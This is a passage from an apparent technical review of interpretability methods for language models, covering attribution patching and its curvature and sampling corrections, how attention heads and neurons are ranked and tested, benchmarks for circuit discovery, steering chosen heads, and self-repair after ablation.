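The score is (2.0 + 0 + 22 × 0.02) / 23 = 0.106. The divisor is 23 because removing the component's own layer always gives zero. This score is about half of the true effect but five times the ordinary estimate, so the component moves up the list of candidates for a real patch.

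GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or about half that if the code reuses intermediate results. Among the Pythia-12B neurons whose estimates it corrected most, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which indicates strong cancellation. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. GradDrop helped less with averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

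### Where to take the gradient

Nanda compared estimates with real patches on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention weights and most whole layers, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP.

Part of the reason is that the model divides the stream by a measure of its size before each layer uses it. If a patch replaces a stream of (3, 0) with (0, 3), the normalised stream changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but a straight-line estimate gives (1, 1). The estimate adds the new content without removing the old, because slightly shrinking a vector does not change its normalised value. It can be far off even after the last layer, where a real patch of the whole stream must score exactly 1. Nanda suggests treating the divisor as a constant, which gives the right answer in this example but would give a wrong one if the model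 used the normalisation as part of its calculation.

Researchers can take the gradient for a neuron at the input z to its activation function f, or at the output f(z). Patching either one has exactly the same effect, but the gradient estimates differ greatly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a median error in Pythia-410M of 35.2 per cent for z and 4.3 per cent for f(z). Kramár and colleagues use f(z) because it gives more accurate estimates and requires no extra computation.

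### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang also extend the Taylor expansion by one term. If δ is the change a′ − a, then:

patch effect = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describe how each entry of the gradient changes with each entry of a. The middle term is usually the largest part of the error in attribution patching. Two backward passes can compute it without building the whole table. The first gives ∇M, and the second, applied to the number ∇M · δ, gives the Hessian-vector product Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ.

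Comparing the correction with the original estimate gives a reliability score:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

A score near 0 means the correction is small relative to the estimate. A score near 1 means the two are about the same size, so the correction could cancel the estimate or double it.

In the example where the score gap falls from 6 to −1, the correction is −0.060 and the reliability score is 3.5, which clearly indicates that the gradient estimate is unreliable. The corrected estimate is still poor because the curvature also changes over the course of the patch. Zhang and Wang therefore divide large patches into K equal steps and compute a new gradient and correction at each one. In theory, the remaining error falls roughly in proportion to 1/K².

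| Calculation | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | −0.017 |
| Gradient and correction at the start | −0.077 |
| Gradient and correction in seven steps | −0.742 |
| Actual change | −0.729 |

The method was tested on attention heads in several models. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The name task used swapped names, and the factual prompts had one token replaced by a random one.

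| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error on the name task. The patches were so large that the second-order term overshot, and bringing the error back down took at least three steps. On factual prompts, even five steps removed little of the error.

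Estimation errors can change a ranking, as they did for head 4.11 of GPT-2 small (L4H11 in Zhang and Wang). Actual patching on 50 prompts gave the head an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score was 1.32. Zhang and Wang say the head detects repeated tokens, although Wang and colleagues had classified it as one that records the previous token.

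As a general warning sign, the score is sensitive but not very precise. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the components it flagged had errors that large. Computing the score takes the same Hessian-vector product as the correction, so flagging a component saves no computation compared with correcting it once. The score is more useful for deciding which components to actually patch or to correct in several steps.

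### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component. They criticise earlier corrections for dealing only with nonlinearity at the component itself. As evidence, they report that second derivatives taken through the whole network were 2 to 66 times as large as those of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated.

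Their own error figures for neurons suggest otherwise. Only the activation function lies between z and f(z), yet taking the gradient after it instead of before it reduced the median error from 35.2 to 4.3 per cent. The chain rule can explain the conflict:

d²M/dz² = M′ f″(z) + M″ f′(z)²

M′ and M″ are the first and second derivatives of the output measure with respect to the neuron's activation. Zhang and Wang compare the left side with f″(z) alone, leaving out M′, which is how strongly the neuron influences the output. M′ varies from neuron to neuron, so the left side and f″(z) could be almost uncorrelated even if the activation function caused most of the error.

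Their conclusion is more plausible for head outputs, which enter the residual stream without first passing through another nonlinear function. But they patched head outputs rather than queries and keys, so their experiments do not test the softmax correction on the patches Kramár and colleagues designed it for.

### Connections, paths and relevance

Syed and colleagues apply attribution patching to the connections between components, a method called edge attribution patching. A connection's score is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input:

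edge estimate = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂(input of the later component)

The same three passes are enough to score all the connections. Scoring the 32,491 connections that Zhang and Wang count in GPT-2 small took 1.6 seconds on 100 examples.

The estimates can be rough. In a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in real patch effects and tended to be about twice as large as those effects. For the connections with the largest errors, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so estimates based on the initial slope were too large. The estimates were still good enough for discarding unimportant connections. Running Automatic Circuit Discovery on the remaining connections recovered the known circuit better than using the estimates alone.

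Integrated gradients replace the slope at the start with the average slope along the path from a to a′. With enough points, this gives the exact patch effect. In the attention example, averaging the slope at the midpoints of seven equal steps gives −0.733. However, doing this separately for each head with ten points takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, while actually patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes. Ten points also left an error of 64 per cent on the factual prompts in Pythia-410M. Either the output changes too abruptly for ten points to capture, or something other than curvature contributes to the error.

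A faster version moves all the components along their paths together, so ten points take ten forward and ten backward passes in total. But the gradient for one head then reflects changes in all the other components, and the estimate mixes the head's own effect with its interactions with them.

Relevance patching keeps the three passes of attribution patching but replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each layer's components by fixed rules, some of which keep the total constant. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) report that for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on the two-name task, relevance patching's estimates have a correlation of 0.956 with real patch effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

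The choice among these estimates can change the resulting circuit. Li and Subramani compared relevance patching with the fast version of integrated gradients on six tasks. The two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.36, and their circuits for the same task shared 23 per cent of the components that appeared in either one. With integrated gradients alone, circuits for two different tasks shared 56 per cent.

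### Learning the errors from a few patches

Patching a component measures its true effect, which shows how far off its gradient estimate was. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) introduce Guided-AP in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. The method patches a few components and uses the errors in their estimates to improve the estimates for the others.

On a single prompt, the errors in the estimates for many components have the same sign, so adding one number to all the estimates can improve most of them. The researchers allowed 256 real patches per layer and used 64 of them on a sample of neurons with small, medium and large estimates. They added the sample's median error to the estimate for every unpatched neuron. They used the other 192 patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

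The median works better than the mean here because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03, a good correction for a typical neuron, while the mean is 0.20, which would make most estimates worse. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers took the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the total error rose in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

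The natural alternative to Guided-AP is to spend the same time patching the neurons with the largest estimates and leave the other estimates uncorrected. In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP's average error was lower than this method's by 17 per cent on the name task, 26 per cent on factual prompts and 20 per cent on subject–verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, it was 14 to 18 per cent lower. Both methods found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so the gain came from more accurate estimates for the others.

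A component's estimates tend to have similar errors on different prompts of the same task, and Guided-AP uses this to correct averages over many prompts. The researchers made 1,600 real patches across 50 prompts and computed the average error for each patched head. They then added this error to the head's average estimate on 100 new prompts, where they made no patches.

On factual prompts, this lowered the error of the averages by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models, although the patches covered only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads. Averaging the 1,600 measured effects directly, without the gradient estimates, gave errors 6 to 15 times as large as Guided-AP's. Most heads had no measurements, and the others had few.

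The correction can also make the averages less accurate, as it did by 52 per cent on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If a head's average error is 0.10, a correction of 0.15 helps but one of 0.25 makes the estimate worse. The researchers had patched each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts may not have been typical.

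### When to estimate, correct or measure

Patching attention heads directly is often fast enough that there is little reason to estimate a single head's effect from gradients. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 patches in batches on factual prompts in Qwen3-8B in 14 seconds, an average of less than a hundredth of a second per patch. At that rate, patching all 1,152 heads on 200 pairs of prompts would take about 34 minutes.

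Neurons are different because there are so many. The table compares methods on the name task in Gemma-2-9B, for one layer of 14,336 neurons on one prompt. The error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

| Method | Seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.29 | 1.47% |
| Patching the largest estimates | 2.61 | 1.29% |
| Guided-AP | 2.69 | 0.95% |
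| One curvature correction for each of 256 neurons | 18.69 | 1.32% |
| Four-step correction for each of 256 neurons | 131.52 | 1.31% |
| Patching every neuron | 125.24 | 0 |

If the other layers take about as long, patching every neuron in the model's 42 layers would take nearly an hour and a half per prompt, or about 12 days for 200 prompts. Attribution patching would take a minute or two for all 200, because the same three passes cover every layer. Its total error is small here, so a researcher who only wants the neurons with the largest effects can estimate every neuron's effect and then patch the highest-ranked ones.

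The curvature correction does badly in this comparison. Correcting 256 neurons in four steps took longer than patching all 14,336, because each correction needs its own backward passes while a real patch needs only a forward pass. Zhang and Wang describe a faster version in which one Hessian-vector product serves every component. But component i's share of that product is:

½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

The terms where j differs from i measure interactions with other components, so the shared calculation no longer corrects the estimated effect of patching i alone. If only a few components have doubtful estimates, actually patching them is faster and gives the exact effects.

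Guided-AP is worth using when the many small effects matter, for example when comparing how widely a behaviour is spread across a layer. The time it saves depends on the task. To bring the error on the name task below 1 per cent, patching the components with the largest estimated effects took 16.4 seconds per layer, against 2.1 for Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, 32 real patches were enough and took less than half a second. For averages over many prompts, Guided-AP saves more time than its initial measurements take only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts, and only on tasks where the correction helps.

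Whole residual streams call for real patches from the start, because there are few of them and a linear estimate suits them poorly. Pairs of heads like C and D also need real joint patches, because even a perfect estimate of each head's separate effect would be zero.

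## How components are ranked and how stable the rankings are

After measuring or estimating each component's effect, researchers sort the components by it and usually study only those at the top. The order depends on whether they use the sign of an effect or only its size, and on how they combine results from different prompts. They decide separately where to end the list.

### From effects to an order

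Suppose a model has four heads whose effects on the logit difference add up to 1.0. The table sorts them in two ways and gives the running total.

| Place | Signed ranking | Total | Ranking by size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (1.2) | 1.2 | A (1.2) | 1.2 |
| 2 | C (0.3) | 1.5 | B (−0.6) | 0.6 |
| 3 | D (0.1) | 1.6 | C (0.3) | 0.9 |
| 4 | B (−0.6) | 1.0 | D (0.1) | 1.0 |

The signed ranking is useful for finding heads that help the model give the right answer, but it puts B last even though B's effect is the second largest in size. Ranking by size is useful for explaining what the model does, because its first three heads together come close to the full model's 1.0, while the first three in the signed ranking exceed it by 0.6.

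Researchers can rank components by their average effect over prompts, or rank them on each prompt and count how often each one comes near the top. Tan and colleagues combine the two ideas by multiplying a head's effect by the share of tasks on which that effect is at least 0.01. With five tasks, a head with an effect of 0.10 scores 0.02 if it reaches this threshold on only one task, and a head with an effect of 0.03 scores 0.03 if it reaches the threshold on all five.

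The simplest cut-off is a fixed number or share of components. Stöhr and colleagues instead tested the top heads together, replacing the outputs of the top k heads with averages and looking for the smallest k that removed at least 90 per cent of the logit difference. The loss also had to stay above 90 per cent at every larger k they tested, in case it dipped as more heads were replaced.

In Gemma3-4B, this rule gave between one and five heads on most datasets. It gave 11 and 31 heads on two sets of questions about which object was in front, where the model's accuracy was no better than chance. On those two sets, the full logit difference was so small that minor fluctuations were large by comparison. Stöhr and colleagues used the median over all 12 datasets, which was one head.

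### Testing a ranking

Components at the top of a ranking are there partly because of luck. Suppose 1,000 attention heads have no real effect, and the average effect measured for each one has a standard error of 0.01. The largest of the 1,000 averages will typically be about 0.032, but the expected effect of that head on new prompts is zero. Researchers therefore need separate prompts to measure the effects of the components they chose. If they also choose the cut-off by comparing results, they need a third set of prompts for choosing it.

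Resampling shows how much the order depends on the particular prompts. From a set of 200 prompt pairs, a researcher draws 200 at random, allowing repeats, and ranks the components again. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of a head's ranks gives an interval for its rank. If two heads have effects of 0.30 and 0.28, and the difference has a standard error of 0.02, their order will reverse in about 16 per cent of the repetitions, so reporting them as first and second would overstate how certain the order is.

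This interval covers only variation from the choice of prompts, not from the second prompt, the output measure or the estimation method. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) cite 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues on how sensitive circuit estimates are to such choices, and use resampling for their own comparisons.

Removing any large group of components harms a model to some extent, so a chosen group needs a random group for comparison. Li and Subramani draw the random group from outside the circuit, with the same number of attention heads and MLPs, and calculate:

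necessity = (accuracy without random group − accuracy without circuit) / original accuracy

If the original accuracy is 90 per cent, and removing the two groups leaves 70 and 10 per cent, the necessity is 0.67. Circuits were selected on 1,000 prompts, and accuracy was measured on 200 others. For Boolean logic problems, the circuits contained mostly the same components from prompt to prompt, but the necessity was low. A ranking can therefore be stable even when the task doesn't depend much on the top-ranked components.

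The random components used for comparison should also come from the same layers as the ranked ones. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on completing patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next symbol is B. It examined heads that attend to the repeated symbol and heads that attend to the odd one out. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 800 odd-one-out heads lowered accuracy from 71.5 to 63.5 per cent, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50 per cent. This made the odd-one-out heads seem unusually unimportant, but the random heads did not come from the same layers.

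In another test, removing 130 repeated-symbol heads lowered performance by 5.5 percentage points, while removing 130 odd-one-out heads from the same or nearby layers lowered it by 15 points. Removing repeated-symbol heads had done more damage when heads were chosen from across the whole network, so matching the layers reversed the order. The layer-matched test also used different odd-one-out heads, because they could not be chosen solely by how well they fitted the description. The reversal is still a good reason not to compare groups of heads from different depths.

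The last check is to intervene on the whole group at once, because the components' separate effects may not add up to their joint effect. Pinier and colleagues ranked heads by gradient estimates on open-ended prompts, then removed them in that order on multiple-choice prompts. Removing the top 125 of the 5,120 heads in Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy to below 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing among four options. Across 17 models, removing the top 12.5 per cent of heads lowered accuracy by 42.6 points more than removing random heads. They also ranked heads by how closely their outputs resembled recordings of human brain activity on the same patterns. Removing heads in that order lowered accuracy by at most 12.8 points more than removing random heads, and reaching that maximum took almost twice as many heads.

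### Three measures of agreement

To check their gradient estimates, Pinier and colleagues patched every head in Llama-3.1-70B and compared the estimated and measured effects in several ways.

| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correlation of effects | 0.983 |
| Correlation of ranks | 0.60 |
| Shared heads in the top 20 | 95% |
| Shared heads in the top 50 | 90% |
| Shared heads in the top 150 | 91% |

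These figures are compatible because each one gives weight to different heads. An invented model with six heads has the same pattern:

| Head | Real effect | Estimate | Real rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.65 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.00 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.03 | 6 | 3 |

The effects correlate at 0.995, because A and B are so far from the rest that they almost determine the correlation. The ranks correlate at only 0.43, because rank correlation counts every head equally and the estimates reverse the order of the last four. The top two heads are the same in both lists, but the top three are not.

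Most heads in a large model have effects near zero, so a tiny error can move one of them past hundreds of others in the ranking. A rank correlation of 0.60 therefore doesn't prevent researchers from finding the most important heads. It does matter for claims that use the whole list, such as a claim that a head's importance rises with some other property. Pinier and colleagues conclude that the full rankings are "not interchangeable", though they checked this on only one of their 17 models.

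The overlap between two lists can be measured in more than one way. If two top-20 lists share 19 heads, the overlap is 95 per cent of each list. The Jaccard index is the number of shared heads divided by the number that appear in at least one list, which gives 19/21, or 0.90. For two top-10 lists that share five heads, the two measures are 50 per cent and 0.33.

Ties can change the result much more. Sheng and Fu compared a dense version of an eight-layer transformer that predicts the next step of a short logical proof with a version that had 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero during training. For each version, they took the ten heads to which an automatic circuit search had assigned the most connections. The Jaccard index between the two lists was 0.666.

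However, many heads had the same count, and the code broke ties by taking heads in numerical order. If 100 heads tie for ten places in both models, this rule picks the same ten for both, even if the models have nothing in common. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the index fell from 0.666 to 0.028, although the circuits and counts had not changed.

Overlap between rankings should also be compared with chance. Sheng and Fu repeated their circuit search on the same model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. The Jaccard index was between 0.78 and 0.80, but in the sparse model, random choices from the available groups gave 0.75 to 0.77 because there were few groups to choose from. A measure that gives more weight to the top of the list distinguished repeated searches from chance more clearly, with values of 0.86 to 0.88 for repeated searches and about 0.4 for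 random orders.

### Stability across prompts and tasks

Li and Subramani counted a head or MLP as shared if it was selected for at least half of the prompts. These shared components made up most of those selected for a typical prompt. Their average share fell to 60.8 per cent when a component had to be selected for 85 per cent of prompts, and to 38.5 per cent when it had to be selected for all of them.

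A component can also rank near the top for every prompt because the model needs it for every task. To test this, Li and Subramani measured accuracy on a task after removing that task's circuit, and again after removing the circuits for five other tasks. The table shows how much more accuracy fell, in percentage points, when they removed the task's own circuit.

| Units in the circuit | Integrated gradients | Relevance patching |
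|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The circuits of heads and MLPs were stable across prompts but hardly specific to their tasks, while the neuron circuits were task-specific but changed from prompt to prompt. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same 14 MLPs and three heads appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. In Gemma 2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more interpretable parts, gave results close to those for neurons.

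Researchers would expect rankings for related skills to overlap somewhat. When Stöhr and colleagues ranked the 832 heads in the language part of Ministral3-3B separately for left and right, above and below, and front and behind, six heads were in the top ten each time. Without an unrelated task for comparison, we can't tell whether these six heads handle directions in particular or questions about pictures in general.

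Rankings can also differ within what looks like a single task. Sun compared 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma 2-2B, which differed in how many digits each number had. Grouping the kinds whose rankings of connections had a correlation of at least 0.6 gave about five clusters. Problems with a longer first number were in a different cluster from those with a longer second number, although the order of the numbers does not affect their sum. The model's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders. A ranking averaged over all additions would hide the difference between the two orders.

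At a threshold of 0.4, all 64 kinds formed one cluster. The rank correlations cover all the model's connections, most of which probably have very small effects, so they may understate how much the rankings agree on the most important connections. Within a cluster, the circuits made from the top 200 connections had many connections in common.

### Comparing separately trained models

Sheng and Fu also compared the dense and sparse models using real interventions. They patched each of the 1,024 heads on nine proof tasks and took the ten heads with the largest effects on each task. The two models' top-ten sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.00585, and replacing the heads' outputs with averages gave the same figure.

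Two lists of ten heads that share one head have an index of 1/19, and averaging this with zeros for the other eight tasks gives 0.00585. The two models therefore shared exactly one head across all nine comparisons. Random lists would share 0.88 heads on average across the nine, so the overlap is about what chance would produce.

That number is weak evidence that the models work differently, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with all their weights, leaves the network's calculations unchanged. Two separately trained models could therefore have heads with identical functions under different numbers, and this comparison would find no overlap. In an example that Sheng and Fu examined closely, both models followed the same broad route from reading the proof to writing the answer, but used different components. Comparing heads by number makes more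 sense when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other. For separately trained models, researchers need to compare what the heads do.

### A benchmark for rankings

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark to compare methods without relying on one cut-off. Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on up to 100 per cent, ten sizes in all, and replaces the values on the other connections with those from a second prompt. For each circuit C, it calculates:

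faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every connection replaced. Two scores summarise the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The first is the area under the curve, which is high for rankings that put helpful connections first. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which is low for rankings whose circuits behave like the full model, with 0 the best possible score.

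The four heads from the start of this section illustrate the difference. With circuits of zero to four heads, the signed ranking scores 1.20 on the first measure and the ranking by size scores 0.80. On the second measure, where lower is better, the signed ranking scores 0.45 and the ranking by size scores 0.30.

The final evaluation uses private data so that methods cannot be tuned to it. In the two-name task, for example, the private sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public ones. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to do this task using a circuit they knew in advance. For that model, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

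The table averages the published scores for the second measure over 11 combinations of model and task. It covers the methods that Mueller and colleagues could run on all 11.

| Method | Distance from full model | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients along the activations | 0.09 | 0.81 |
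| Integrated gradients for whole components | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Similarity of outputs and inputs | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients along the inputs perform best overall, though the lead over ordinary attribution patching is small on this measure. Selecting whole components scores badly partly because the benchmark counts keeping a component as keeping all its outgoing connections. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to ranking connections than to ranking heads.

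Actually patching every connection was too slow for most of the models, and it was not always the most accurate method where it was feasible. On the two-name task, it scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.49 for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, much worse than the 0.03 that integrated gradients along the inputs scored for the same model. Its score for the known circuit was 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest they used too few examples because each one took so long. They also point out that even exact measurements of each connection's separate effect may not predict the effect of replacing many connections together. Yet a method that optimises many connections at once was not the most accurate either.

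The distance score depends mostly on large circuits. Half the area comes from circuits with 50 to 100 per cent of the connections, and only about 1 per cent comes from circuits with less than 1 per cent of them. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 2 per cent of the connections and everything from 5 per cent upwards would score 0.035. Several methods score 0.03 for GPT-2 small on the two-name task, so researchers can learn little from small differences in score about the first few connections, which are the ones they usually examine.

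### Choosing heads to steer

A ranking is also useful if it helps someone improve a model. Stöhr and colleagues used theirs to choose heads for steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. For each chosen head, they computed its average output μ and the direction v that separates opposite answers such as "left" and "right". They then changed the head's output h to:

h + α ((h − μ) · v) v

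With α set to 2.75, this increases the head's contribution to whichever answer its output already supports on that picture. An output close to the head's average hardly changes.

| Model | Heads steered | Accuracy before | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 of 272 | 69.4% | 7.9 |
| Ministral3-3B | 7 of 832 | 85.0% | 6.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 of 1,152 | 96.5% | 1.4 |

Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains, so the choice of heads mattered. This control does not show that the heads found by patching are better than those found by probing, the more common method. The heads were ranked on the same three collections of pictures used in the steering tests, and a different kind of picture would be a harder test. On general questions about pictures, the average F1 score, an accuracy measure that accounts for both false positives and false negatives,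 fell by up to 1.9 points.

The steered heads are not a complete mechanism. When Stöhr and colleagues kept the top heads and replaced the rest with averages, they had to keep at least 71 per cent of all heads for the models to recover half of the original logit difference. Steering can still work because it needs heads that influence the answer and leaves the rest of the network running.

### Deciding which heads keep full attention

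Full attention compares each token with every earlier token, which becomes slow on long texts. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, which is faster but loses detail. In HydraHead, Tan and colleagues kept full attention in some of Qwen3-1.7B's heads and gave the others linear attention.

One study ranked attention heads on 40 prompt pairs from five tasks that involve finding a fact in a long text. It used path patching to trace each head's effect, and a head scored highly if it affected the answer directly or through other important heads. The ranking was stable after about six examples. The study kept full attention in the top quarter of heads, replaced it in the others, and trained the new model to imitate the original.

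The table compares this with an otherwise identical architecture that keeps full attention in a fixed quarter of the heads in every layer. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Fixed quarter | Ranked heads |
|---|---|---|
| One key, 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 85.6 | 98.7 |
| One key, 64,000 to 256,000 tokens | 62.6 | 81.7 |
| Several keys, 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Several keys, 64,000 to 256,000 tokens | 13.7 | 25.9 |
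| Harder reasoning | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| Easier reasoning | 62.6 | 62.7 |

Choosing heads at random within each layer gave almost the same results as the fixed quarter, and choosing them at random across the whole network gave worse results, so an uneven spread over the layers does not explain the improvement. With the ranking, a model that kept full attention in only one head in eight matched the long-text performance of a model that kept full attention in one layer in four.

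The ranking helped most on the kind of task used to produce it. The long-text tests use the same five types of retrieval problem as the 40 prompt pairs, although the texts are at least four times as long. The gain was 3 points on harder reasoning and almost zero on easier reasoning.

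## When a measured effect is misread

Suppose that copying one attention head's clean output into a corrupted run closes 60 per cent of the gap in logit difference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims", and for a narrow claim that is fair: with these prompts and this replacement value, changing the head changed the output by this much. Researchers usually want to say more, namely that the head makes the decision. That conclusion needs three further premises:

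1. The rest of the network did not compensate for the patch.
2. The patched network was in a state that it could reach by itself.
3. A component that moves the answer performs the step under study.

Many researchers then edit or steer the model at the head they found, and ignore the heads that showed no effect. This assumes that the head is the right place to intervene and that a component that showed no effect has no role. Any of the five assumptions can be wrong.

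### Later components can compensate

Later components can partly make up for the loss of an earlier one, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* calculates it as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 directly to the logit of the right token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The patch effect alone understates the head's direct contribution by more than half.

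Wang and colleagues noticed this compensation in 2022 in the backup heads of the two-name task, and McGrath and colleagues found it in whole layers in 2023. Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in the McGrath study at about 70 per cent. They point out that an important component is usually still visible, because the remaining 30 per cent of a large effect is fairly large.

The 2024 work on self-repair extended the measurements to single heads on ordinary text. In seven models, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied so much from token to token that no fixed percentage could correct for it. On some tokens, removing a helpful head even raised the correct token's logit.

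Some of this happens without any component taking over. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number before computing the logits, and everything left in the stream counts for more. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The researchers estimate that this rescaling offsets roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

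### Patching a head and its backups together

A natural way to handle self-repair is to patch a head together with its backups, which must be found first. To find them, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the heads already known to matter, then ranks the heads by how much their effect grows.

On the two-name task in GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, and the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

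The new ranking separated the known backups from other heads with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best ranking based on the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of the name movers in particular. Freezing the backups at their ordinary outputs, which kept them from responding, removed a further 0.57 of the logit difference.

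The method has less support outside this circuit. In 12 tests covering four types of head, agreement between the ranking and the repair each head carried out averaged only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

Calling these heads backups suggests that they wait for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they respond to the earlier signal all along. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on one statement towards their value on a matched statement with the opposite answer. If λ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the other statement's value, the contribution of a later unit was close to a straight line:

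contribution = b + γλ

Of 81 later units, 68 had a reliable slope, and in 52 of these the slope γ was negative, so their contribution rose steadily as the signal weakened. A unit that switches on only after a failure would instead stay flat and then jump. Seven of the ten GPT-2 small heads that could be tested on the two-name task behaved the same way as the 52 units. The other experiment fits this gradual pattern, since the backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model and their response grew with each name mover removed. However, the main evidence for a straight-line relationship comes from a single true-or-false task.

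The meaning of a small patch effect depends on how other components compensate. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit. In one network, a later neuron always subtracts 70 per cent of whatever the head adds. In another, a backup component adds 0.7 only when the head is missing. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3 in both networks, but the head's net contribution to an ordinary run is 0.3 in the first and 1.0 in the second.

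Other heads can compensate for a removed head in two ways at once. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. These heads copy information from earlier text. Backup heads then contributed more, and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a token that the model is already predicting, almost completely stopped lowering it. A joint patch that included only the backup heads would therefore miss part of the compensation.

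The backups were also hard to trace through their connections. When the researchers removed the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the backups' inputs but left the heads in place, the backups did not compensate, so their response must depend on a less direct route.

### Mixed states that no prompt produces

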